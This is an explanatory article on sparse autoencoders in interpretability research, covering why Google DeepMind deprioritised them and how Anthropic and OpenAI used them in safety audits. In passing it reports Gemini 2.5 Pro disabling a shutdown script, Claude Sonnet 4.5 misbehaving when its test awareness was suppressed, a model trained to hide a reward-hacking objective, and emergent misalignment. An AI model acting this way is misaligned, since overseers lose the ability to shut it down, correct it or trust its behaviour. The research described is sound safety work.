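# Why AI safety researchers cooled on sparse autoencoders while other fields kept adopting them

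## What sparse autoencoders are and how they spread

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that re-expresses the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. This state consists of long vectors of numbers that mean little to a human reader. The SAE rewrites each vector as a short list of active features from a very large set, and many of those features correspond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and they became one of the field's most popular tools between 2023 and early 2025. Many AI safety researchers then lowered their expectations of SAEs, while groups in biology, computer vision and applied machine learning kept adopting them.

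### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers for the token, called an activation, with several hundred entries in a small model and thousands in a large one. Any information the model has computed about the token so far, such as whether it belongs to a French sentence, must be encoded in those numbers, because the later layers use them as input.

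The obvious way to read an activation, one entry (or neuron) at a time, mostly fails in language models. It sometimes works in image classifiers, where some neurons respond to curves and little else. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

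The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic proposed it in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore represent each feature as its own direction, spread across many neurons, with some interference between features. This interference does little harm as long as the features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs, because sparse features rarely occur together.

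Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They generated artificial inputs with twenty features of declining importance and trained a tiny network to compress them into five dimensions and then recover them. A purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. They then added a ReLU, a step that turns negative numbers into zero. As the features became rarer, this network stored more than five, at first by placing two features in exactly opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

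Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a rival view that they arise incidentally, from noise and regularisation during training. Bricken and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in models they had trained so that only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition. They explained this using an example with a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with a different next token. If the neuron fires for one context only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. The superposition hypothesis was challenged again in 2026. SAEs are based on a working assumption taken from this hypothesis, that every activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a large set,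 each with its own strength.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes an activation *x* with *n* entries and computes a strength for each of *M* features, where *M* is larger than *n*, in practice anywhere from a few times larger to several hundred times:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

The second, the decoder, multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction $d_i$ and adds up the results:

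$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights *W*, the biases *b* and the directions so as to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)$$

The squared distance between *x* and its copy is the reconstruction error. The other term, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by the constant λ. Researchers also have to fix the length of the directions or include it in the penalty, because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions. Researchers don't supply labels or specify which features the SAE should find.

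Suppose, as a simplified example, that a layer has two neurons and its SAE has four features, which respond to French text, computer code, sport and cookery. The model reads a French match report and produces the activation (2.0, 1.0). The encoder compares that vector with each feature's direction, subtracts a bias of 0.1 and sets negative results to zero.

| Feature | Direction | Match with (2.0, 1.0) | Strength after bias and ReLU |
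|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Computer code | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2.0 | 0 |
| Sport | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Cookery | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.0 | 0 |

Two features remain active. The decoder computes 1.9 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.9 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1.86, 0.98), which is close to the original. Neither neuron alone would reveal much about the text's content, since French text and sport both raise the first neuron's activation, and French text and cookery both raise the second's. French and code have opposite directions, so in a text that mixed them equally, the two would cancel and neither feature would be active.

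The example also shows a known flaw in the penalty. With λ = 0.2, the loss is 0.02 for the error plus 0.2 × 2.8 for the strengths, or 0.58. A perfect copy, with strengths of 2.0 and 1.0, would have a loss of 0.60, so training leads to the slightly wrong answer. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, removed this bias by replacing the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the *K* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. With *K* = 2, the example comes out exactly right. Google DeepMind preferred a variant named JumpReLU, which leaves a strength unchanged if it is above a threshold and sets it to zero if it is below. Each feature has its own threshold, set during training. Unlike plain TopK, JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary from token to token.

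The proportions are far more extreme in real SAEs. The largest SAE in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. It was trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model at the time. The copy is also much less faithful than in the example. A standard test replaces the model's true activation with the copy and measures how much worse the model then predicts text. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

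A low loss does not guarantee meaningful features. The same study points out that an infinitely wide SAE could give every possible activation its own entry and copy it perfectly with one active feature, while revealing no structure. For this reason, some researchers avoid the word "feature" for what an SAE learns. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses "latent" instead and reserves "feature" for the concepts that the model itself is presumed to use.

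### How features get their names

A trained SAE produces numbered features without descriptions. To learn what feature 2,937 responds to, a researcher collects the passages that activate it most and looks for what they share. It also helps to check weaker activations, because a neuron or feature can seem to respond to one thing when strongly active but respond to many different things when weakly active. Bricken and colleagues had one member of their team score features and neurons across the whole range of activation strengths, without knowing which were which. On a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the scorer could not even guess what the neuron responded to.

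This kind of reading is too slow for any team to do for millions of features. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to interpret neurons in the older model GPT-2, and SAE researchers adopted the procedure for features. In this procedure, called automated interpretation, researchers give a language model passages marked with the feature's strength on each token, and the model writes a short description of the feature. They then give the model that description and new passages without the strengths, and it predicts the strengths. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

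Scores for feature descriptions vary widely. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists the first five features of one dictionary, whose order is arbitrary. Among them, "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, legal terms and case references scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which made it worse than having no description. Cost, at least, is no longer an obstacle. The research group EleutherAI estimated that naming 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 to $8,500, depending on the model used, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

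An explanation can score well and still describe a feature poorly. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scores well because it covers every case in which the feature fires, but it also covers many cases in which the feature doesn't fire. They expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow, because larger SAEs contain more specific features. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons respond to all and only the texts that fit GPT-4's original explanations, and found errors in even the most confident ones.

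### Probes, steering vectors and transcoders

A linear probe, one of several related methods that recur in the dispute over SAEs, is a simple classifier that detects one chosen concept in a model's activations. To detect harmful requests, for example, a researcher collects and labels examples of harmful and harmless ones, then fits a weighted sum of the activation's entries that separates the two groups. Probes take little compute and don't need an SAE, but someone has to choose the concept and find the examples.

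A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations as it generates text, in order to change its behavior. One common way to compute one is to take the average activation on texts that show some quality, such as flattery, and subtract the average on texts that lack it. Researchers can also use the direction of an SAE feature as a steering vector.

Transcoders are similar to SAEs and also use only a few active features at a time, but they predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. Because a transcoder imitates a step of the model's computation, it is useful for tracing how one feature leads to another.

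A baseline is a simpler or established method that researchers compare a new one against. For detecting a concept, the natural baseline is a linear probe on the raw activations, or asking a language model whether the concept is present. For changing a model's behaviour, it may be a steering vector, further training or a plain instruction in the prompt.

### From vision science to Gemma Scope

The two-part loss is much older than language models. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tried to explain why certain cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to short edges at particular angles. They cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels out of ten nature photographs and trained a system of 192 components to rebuild each patch, using a loss that combined squared error with a penalty for spreading activity over many components.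 Most of the components came to resemble the small, tilted edges those cells respond to. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), focused particularly on codes that have more components than the input has dimensions, as SAEs do.

Two groups applied the idea to language models in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham and colleagues studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and found that SAE features earned higher automated interpretability scores than neurons or directions found with older statistical methods. The advantage was clear in the early layers but had almost disappeared by the last. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, used an SAE trained on eight billion activations to break the activations of a one-layer language model with 512 neurons into 4,096 features. They found separate features for Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64,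 a way of writing binary data as text. No single neuron corresponded to any of these features. The reconstruction preserved 79 per cent of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions. They also shuffled the model's weights at random and trained another SAE on the result. Apart from features for single words, they could interpret little of what it produced, which suggests that the richer features came from what the original model had learned and not just from patterns in the text.

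It was unclear whether the method would scale from a one-layer model to a commercial product until May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and Greek, and also to photographs of it, though the SAE had trained on text alone. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Another feature fired on bugs in several programming languages but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Turning it up made the model report an error in correct code, and turning it down made the model predict the output that faulty code would have given without the bug. However, the SAEs' reconstructions left up to 35 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained, and about 65 per cent of the features in the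 largest SAE never fired in a test of ten million tokens.

OpenAI's work on GPT-4 followed in June, but outsiders could study neither company's model directly. On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of SAEs for every layer and sublayer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for parts of the larger 27B. The set contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that making them took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. University groups could now download SAEs they could never have afforded to make. The first papers on proteins appeared late that year. One of them, InterPLM, applied SAEs to a protein language model, which learns from protein sequences much as a text model learns from sentences. By March 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) listed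 thirteen variants of the basic design.

### What safety researchers hoped for

The safety case for SAEs predates the first SAE on a language model. Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Behavioural tests cover only the situations that someone thought to test. A complete, readable list of everything a model represents would in principle cover the rest, including dangers nobody had imagined, the "unknown unknowns". The researchers did not expect the list alone to settle the matter. A model has to represent deception to understand a novel or a fraud trial, so finding a deception feature proves little. They hoped to show instead that the deception features play no part in certain of the model's computations, which requires knowing that no deception feature is missing from the list.

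By 2024 the hopes had become more practical. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), expressed hope for better safeguards against hallucination (the invention of facts) and against deception by autonomous AI agents. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking, flattery and biological weapons, and in one case corrected a false statement by turning up a feature for openness and honesty. Claude normally claims to have forgotten a word when asked to, although it cannot, but with the feature turned up it answered accurately. The researchers warned against reading much into such cases, since their list of features was incomplete and they had not shown that any feature was useful for safety.

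### The split in outline

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized fundamental research on SAEs after weak results on practical tasks. Groups in biology, vision and applied machine learning kept adopting the method through 2025 and into 2026. Google DeepMind still kept SAEs as a tool, and in December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a suite of SAEs and transcoders that, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), covers the whole Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Anthropic used SAEs in audits of its models in 2026. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) proposed that both sides were partly right, because SAEs may do worse than other methods when the concept is known beforehand but still be especially good at finding concepts that nobody has specified.

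## Google DeepMind's case for moving on

The Google DeepMind researchers who stepped back from SAE research were largely those who had built Gemma Scope. Six of the eight people Google DeepMind credited with that release in July 2024 signed the March 2025 post announcing the change. In *Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an invited conference talk a few months before the post, Neel Nanda, who runs the team, had begun to assess publicly how well the method worked and where it fell short.

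Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues opened the March post, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), by pointing out that nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against. The team accepted that SAEs find real structure, far more than chance would produce. But anyone who types an ordinary sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, will see active features whose descriptions fit the text only loosely.

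The usual scores were little help in judging SAEs. Researchers mostly compared SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given number of active features, and by how well a language model could describe the average feature. Smith and colleagues show how an SAE could score well on the second measure while remaining hard to interpret. If nearly all its features each responded to one particular pair of adjacent tokens, the average score would be excellent, because such features are easy to describe. But the few remaining features could be unreadable and still account for most of the activation on every token. The team recommended weighting each feature's score by how often the feature fires.

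The team therefore looked for a test outside interpretability. It reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to serve ambitious goals, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, they should already make something possible that simpler methods do not. The team had largely given up hope that current SAEs recover a single correct set of concepts, and was unsure that such a set exists. An imperfect SAE could still be useful, but the team wanted to see evidence of this on a downstream task, against well-implemented baselines. Coming close to those baselines while working in a different way would also have counted in an SAE's favour, and even a failure would leave a test for future SAEs.

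### The harmful-intent experiment

The team wanted a task that it could score objectively, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs might outperform other methods. It chose detecting harmful intent in users' chatbot prompts, and tested the detectors out of distribution, on prompts that differed in kind from the training data.

The training prompts came from a benchmark of harmful requests and a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers then disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also placed alarming passages inside innocent requests, such as a request to count the words. A harmful prompt was still labelled harmful even when the jailbreak worked, so a detector had to identify what the user wanted, whether or not the model would refuse.

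This produced 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The out-of-distribution examples drew on different collections of prompts and used jailbreaks and innocent framings that never appeared in training. When the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it trained on the weaker ones.

All the detectors read activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The team scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

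A linear probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 on the training data, 1.0 on the validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. A single SAE feature did much worse and failed to fit even the training set, though the best feature from an improved SAE came close to the linear probe in some cases. The researchers then combined between 2 and 50 features, picking those whose average strength differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Five features closed most of the gap, and about twenty fit the training set and classified new prompts of the same kind almost perfectly. But these sparse probes did distinctly worse out of distribution, while the linear probe's score barely fell.

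Smith and colleagues suspected at first that their test was unfair to the SAEs, because the original Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's own responses. The team trained new SAEs on real chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both approaches helped by about the same amount, and fine-tuning closed roughly half the gap to the linear probe. Resetting some of the features before fine-tuning, so that they could learn something new, made no clear difference to detection, and neither did adding the experiment's own prompts to the fine-tuning data.

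A further test showed that the SAEs were losing information that mattered mainly out of distribution. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's copy of each activation instead of the original. The probe's performance dropped by only 0.0018 on ordinary test prompts, but by 0.048 out of distribution. Fine-tuning the SAE reduced the out-of-distribution drop only to 0.039. Probes built from a few features improved much more than that, so fine-tuning probably helped mainly by representing the information the SAE had kept in more useful features.

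### Why the prediction failed

The team had expected the opposite result. It distinguished three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. Noise is specific to the training examples and disappears with enough data. Spurious correlations hold across data like the training examples but not in other data, as when all the harmful examples happen to share a format. The true signal holds in all data. A linear probe can use every entry of an activation, which gives it many ways to pick up spurious correlations. The team expected that a probe limited to a few meaningful features, such as danger or violence, would have to rely on the true signal.

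Smith and colleagues offered several explanations and could not decide between them, but guessed that a mixture was responsible. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail. That would be a fundamental problem if SAEs are supposed to isolate the concepts that safety researchers care about. The labels may instead be at fault, since what counts as harmful depends on the judgement of whoever writes the rules, but then it is odd that a linear probe generalised so well. The SAEs themselves may have learned the relevant concepts in a blurred form or missed some altogether, and better training might fix both faults. They may also have represented the spurious patterns just as clearly as the real ones, in which case a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the real ones.

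One commenter on the post objected that the researchers began with a human concept and looked for it in the model, when the model may use a slightly different concept. An SAE that accurately captured the model's version would score worse than a probe trained on the human labels, but would still be a better guide to the model's behavior. The commenter proposed testing whether SAE features can predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse. The March experiment did not test this, because its labels described the prompts and not the model's responses.

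The SAEs did have one success, which was helping to expose a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked and found that every harmful prompt was an instruction, while the harmless ones included questions, so a detector could have scored well by using punctuation. They also found other accidental differences in formatting and removed them before the final comparison.

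This complicates the main result, because the linear probes were trained on data that the SAEs had helped to clean. Without the clean-up, the probes would presumably have learned the punctuation cue and generalised less well. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this tilted the comparison slightly against SAEs, and doubted that they would have noticed the flaw using linear probes alone. They also cited *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a probing study across 113 datasets in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found similar flaws by looking at the texts that activated a linear probe most strongly.

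### Can one task settle the matter?

Smith and colleagues accepted that a method can fail at one job and be valuable for others, and they called their result disheartening but insufficient by itself. They gave it weight because other groups had reported negative results around the same time, including the 113-dataset study, a test of removing dangerous knowledge from models, and AxBench, a benchmark for steering. Most of the successes that came with a proper comparison involved contrived settings or very simple concepts. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a great advance, convincing successes should be easier to find.

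Nanda also defended the choice of task in an exchange on the social network X, which Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, copied into the comments below the post. Nanda distinguished three early hopes for SAEs: finding "unknown unknowns", representing concepts crisply, and breaking activations down completely. He thought the first was still promising. He argued that the experiment was a concrete test of the other two, since a complete and crisp breakdown should have produced better detectors. Marks disagreed, arguing that even a perfect SAE, with every feature understandable and nothing missing, might not yield sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones.

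Marks's argument is stronger, and Smith and colleagues had conceded much of it by admitting that they were no longer sure an ideal SAE should win. The experiment showed that a cheaper tool was better at detecting harmful intent, but it could not show why. The supporting evidence was also narrower than the number of studies suggests. In probing, steering and removing knowledge, the researcher chooses the concept beforehand, so none of these tasks tests whether SAEs can find something that nobody was looking for. The studies were not fully independent either, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda were two of the five researchers who wrote the 113-dataset study.

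The objection is much weaker against the team's actual decision, which was about how to spend its own time. The team had spent most of a year on an expensive technique in the hope that it would transform the rest of interpretability. A team can reasonably end a commitment that large without proof that the technique is worthless.

### The pragmatic turn

The team turned this experience into a general philosophy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. It announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and would instead work directly on problems it thought mattered for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities.

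The approach has two main parts. The first is to tie each project to a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a goal on future ones. For example, if the goal is to uncover hidden aims in powerful AI systems, a proxy task might be to train a hidden aim into a current model and test whether researchers who haven't been told the aim can find it. The team warned that proxies can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit statements that the model intends to lie might score perfectly on the proxy task and still miss real strategic deception.

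The second part is to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering vectors, linear probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop something more complicated only when they fail. The team's example was an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down in the middle of a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found confusion in its reasoning about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation without using any tool that looks inside the model.

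Google DeepMind's main cautionary example was SAEs. It wrote that for the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether SAEs could provide a readable version of any activation. Its researchers had designed SAEs with lower reconstruction error, but could not say how useful a lower error was or how low it needed to be. Nanda (2025) described the first half of 2024 similarly in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given as the essay came out. The team made progress when it started asking what it could do with the technique. Nanda said SAEs turned out to be "pretty great" at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but did worse than steering vectors and linear probes when the researchers already knew roughly which concept they wanted.

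The essay applies the same verdict to transcoders and other relatives of the SAE. A footnote cites a counterexample from Nguyen and colleagues, who had found SAEs better for detecting personal information in text, though not when all the text was in English.

The argument depends partly on timing. The team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially valued work that would be useful within two to five, in case AGI arrives that soon. It added that research with regular feedback makes faster progress even if AGI is twenty years away. A critic in the comments replied that such reasoning steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. The team had already acknowledged that this objection might be right. Its members disagreed about how much undirected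 research to support, and the team wanted some researchers to continue it. But it claimed that too many already preferred such work because they found it appealing.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which the Google DeepMind team admired, works differently. It tends to start from an interesting question and experiment freely, using measurable tasks mainly to confirm what it has found. Google DeepMind attributed the group's success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where there is a lot left to discover. It doubted that most researchers could copy that success.

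### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The essay's opening example came from Lindsey's team. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misbehaviour and found that the rate on some had fallen to zero. The model had also become much more likely to say that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers suppressed this awareness by subtracting steering vectors from the activations, and misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. In Google DeepMind's account, the best method was a vector computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs had not beaten it, despite years of work aimed partly at finding cleaner directions for this kind of abstract concept.

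The evidence in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* is more mixed. The researchers tried fourteen directions, ten of which were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities". The other four came from pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt described a test or a fictional scenario and the other described a real situation or a neutral one. The researchers subtracted the directions one at a time while the model worked through 100 artificial scenarios that gave it a chance to act unethically.

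Normally the model mentioned the test in more than 80 per cent of these scenarios and misbehaved in none. All fourteen directions made it mention the test significantly less often. Misbehaviour reached 8 to 9 per cent at most and stayed at or below 5 per cent for most directions. Subtracting ten randomly chosen SAE features had a smaller effect on how often the model mentioned the test and produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the result. The effect depended heavily on the scenario. Misbehaviour rose to a few per cent in a set of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research and stayed at zero in a set about financial crime.

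Anthropic did not rank the two kinds of direction overall. In a separate series of longer automated conversations, it singled out one of each because both increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. These were the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content and the contrast between a fictional and a real scenario. The example supports Google DeepMind's modest claim that a steering vector that takes little compute could work, but it is weak evidence that the SAE features worked less well.

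SAEs had also helped to find the problem. Anthropic trained one on a snapshot from partway through the model's later training, then compared how strongly each feature responded in an early version of the model and in the final one. Features for fake and fictional material were among those whose responses had grown most on the misbehaviour tests. This finding and the growing number of explicit remarks led the researchers to concentrate on evaluation awareness. The easily computed vectors were useful once the researchers knew what to suppress. That fits Google DeepMind's own view of what SAEs are good for better than its use of the example suggests.

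Hua, a researcher who works on the same problem, summarised Anthropic's follow-up with the next model, Claude Opus 4.5. Directions from SAE features and from contrasting prompts again reduced the model's remarks about being tested, but this time they had little effect on how often it misbehaved. Hua thought changes in training might have made the model's good behaviour depend less on noticing a test.

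### What the team dropped and what it kept

Google DeepMind stopped prioritizing fundamental SAE research, meaning work to understand and improve the technique itself. It turned to comparing models before and after training, and to studying models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before they answer. Smith and colleagues said they were not committing to giving up on SAEs and did not think others should stop. They suggested that those who continued focus less on lowering reconstruction error and more on known defects such as feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a more general one should cover. They could imagine returning if someone made real progress on such problems.

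The team also kept using SAEs. Smith and Nanda jointly supervised an SAE-based project whose paper came out in December 2025. Gemma Scope 2, released the same month, was far more ambitious than the original. It has SAEs at three points in every layer of the pretrained and chat versions of each size of Gemma 3, ten models in all. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, and describes it as the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab to date.

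McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) wrote in the *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper that they released the suite in response to "a surge of recent work using SAEs" to study how models produce complex behaviour. They were interested in tracing computations across many layers and debugging strange behaviour, and less excited about inventing new kinds of SAE. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind said it hoped the suite would be useful to others.

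The release is consistent with the March decision, since a laboratory with plenty of compute can supply a tool that it no longer studies for its own sake. The release also used some of the March work. The team made the chat SAEs by taking SAEs trained on ordinary text and fine-tuning them on real user prompts and the model's replies, as Smith and colleagues had recommended. McDougall and colleagues also adapted the March post's training penalty on features that fire too often, and eliminated every feature active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Their list of open problems includes finding downstream tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines, the problem that had prompted the March experiment.

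### How far the cooling spread

No other safety group made an announcement as definite as Google DeepMind's. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion to the 113-dataset study, comes closest. It concludes that further work on SAEs in their current form needs more successful applications to justify it, but leaves room for researchers who have a promising idea for a different form. Some of the same people wrote both pieces, so they are not fully independent signs of a change of mind. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, provided more independent evidence when it found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. That result covered only one use, and Apollo did not present it as a withdrawal from SAEs.

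Rob Wiblin interviewed Nanda for the podcast *80,000 Hours* in July 2025. In Wiblin's summary, Nanda thought that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead and that SAEs, the field's biggest bet, had not lived up to initial expectations. Nanda told the podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes". *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a newsletter post by agarriga, describes people telling him that SAEs don't work and implying that he should find another subject. He considered this an overcorrection.

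Many researchers kept working on sparse coding. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, part of an annual survey of technical AI safety, roughly estimates that 50 to 100 full-time researchers worked in the area in 2025, and names OpenAI and Anthropic staff among them. It lists more than forty pieces of work, several co-written by Nanda, as well as critiques that include the March post. The survey treats the new approach as a separate research programme, under the heading *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025).

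How far researchers cooled on SAEs depended largely on what they had hoped for. In the discussion below the March post, a co-author of *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which used SAE features to trace and edit a model's computations, observed that many people had valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", the early hope of listing everything a model represents. Those people had good reason to be disappointed. The co-author himself had never expected that much. He had treated SAEs as an elaborate form of clustering, loosely connected to the model's workings, and had chosen projects for which a vague and partial understanding might already be useful.

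## The case for keeping them in safety audits

Safety researchers who kept using SAEs mostly valued them as a source of leads. Someone checking a new model for dangerous tendencies doesn't know beforehand which ones it has, so they can't yet train a linear probe to detect them. With an SAE, an auditor can look through the active features for anything out of place, such as a concealment feature that is active during routine coding. In these researchers' view, the features can be imperfect because the auditor checks each lead by other means. A misleading label wastes some time, but a missing feature is more serious because the auditor can't tell from the list that it is missing.

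### The hidden-objective audit

Anthropic tested this in March 2025, the month of Google DeepMind's post, in an exercise with a known answer. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training, without admitting that this was its aim. The researchers invented 52 flaws in these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate where it doesn't belong. They trained the model on made-up documents describing the flaws, then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also exploited the remaining flaws, which suggests that it had learned the general aim and not just a set of habits.

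Four teams who knew nothing about the aim or the training then searched the model for anything worrying. Three had its weights and training data, so they could use SAEs. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers. Only the first three teams found the hidden aim.

SAEs helped the auditors trace the model's odd behaviour to its source. Some of the features active during suspicious answers also responded to training documents about flawed graders, so the auditors knew what to read. But the successful teams also provoked the model into revealing behaviour and analysed the training data directly. The documents described the flaws in plain English, so an ordinary text search could find them. The losing team had neither the SAEs nor the data, so its failure is little evidence of how much either one helped. A team with the data but no SAE would have been a much better comparison.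 The exercise may also have overstated how well text search works, because training documents probably wouldn't spell out an aim that a model picked up by accident.

### OpenAI's persona features

OpenAI used SAEs to explain emergent misalignment, a problem other researchers had found. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in several fields and compared its SAE features before and after. They took the features whose activity had grown most and used each as a steering vector to see which affected behaviour.

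The most influential feature responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. These results suggested that the bad examples had caused the misalignment by strengthening a type of character the model had already learned from its original training text.

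A simpler method can find a direction with much the same effect. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, also from June 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues subtracted a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Removing the resulting direction reduced misalignment even in models fine-tuned on other data. They used a different model, so the two results can't be compared directly. The subtraction needs no SAE, but it gives only a direction, which somebody still has to interpret. The SAE feature came with examples of text that activated it, which led to the persona explanation.

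OpenAI returned to the method in December 2025, in a post on debugging misaligned answers. The researchers chose features by estimating how much each contributed to a bad answer compared with a good one, so they no longer needed two versions of the model.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic was by then using SAEs on models it was preparing to release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The researchers used a snapshot from post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots.

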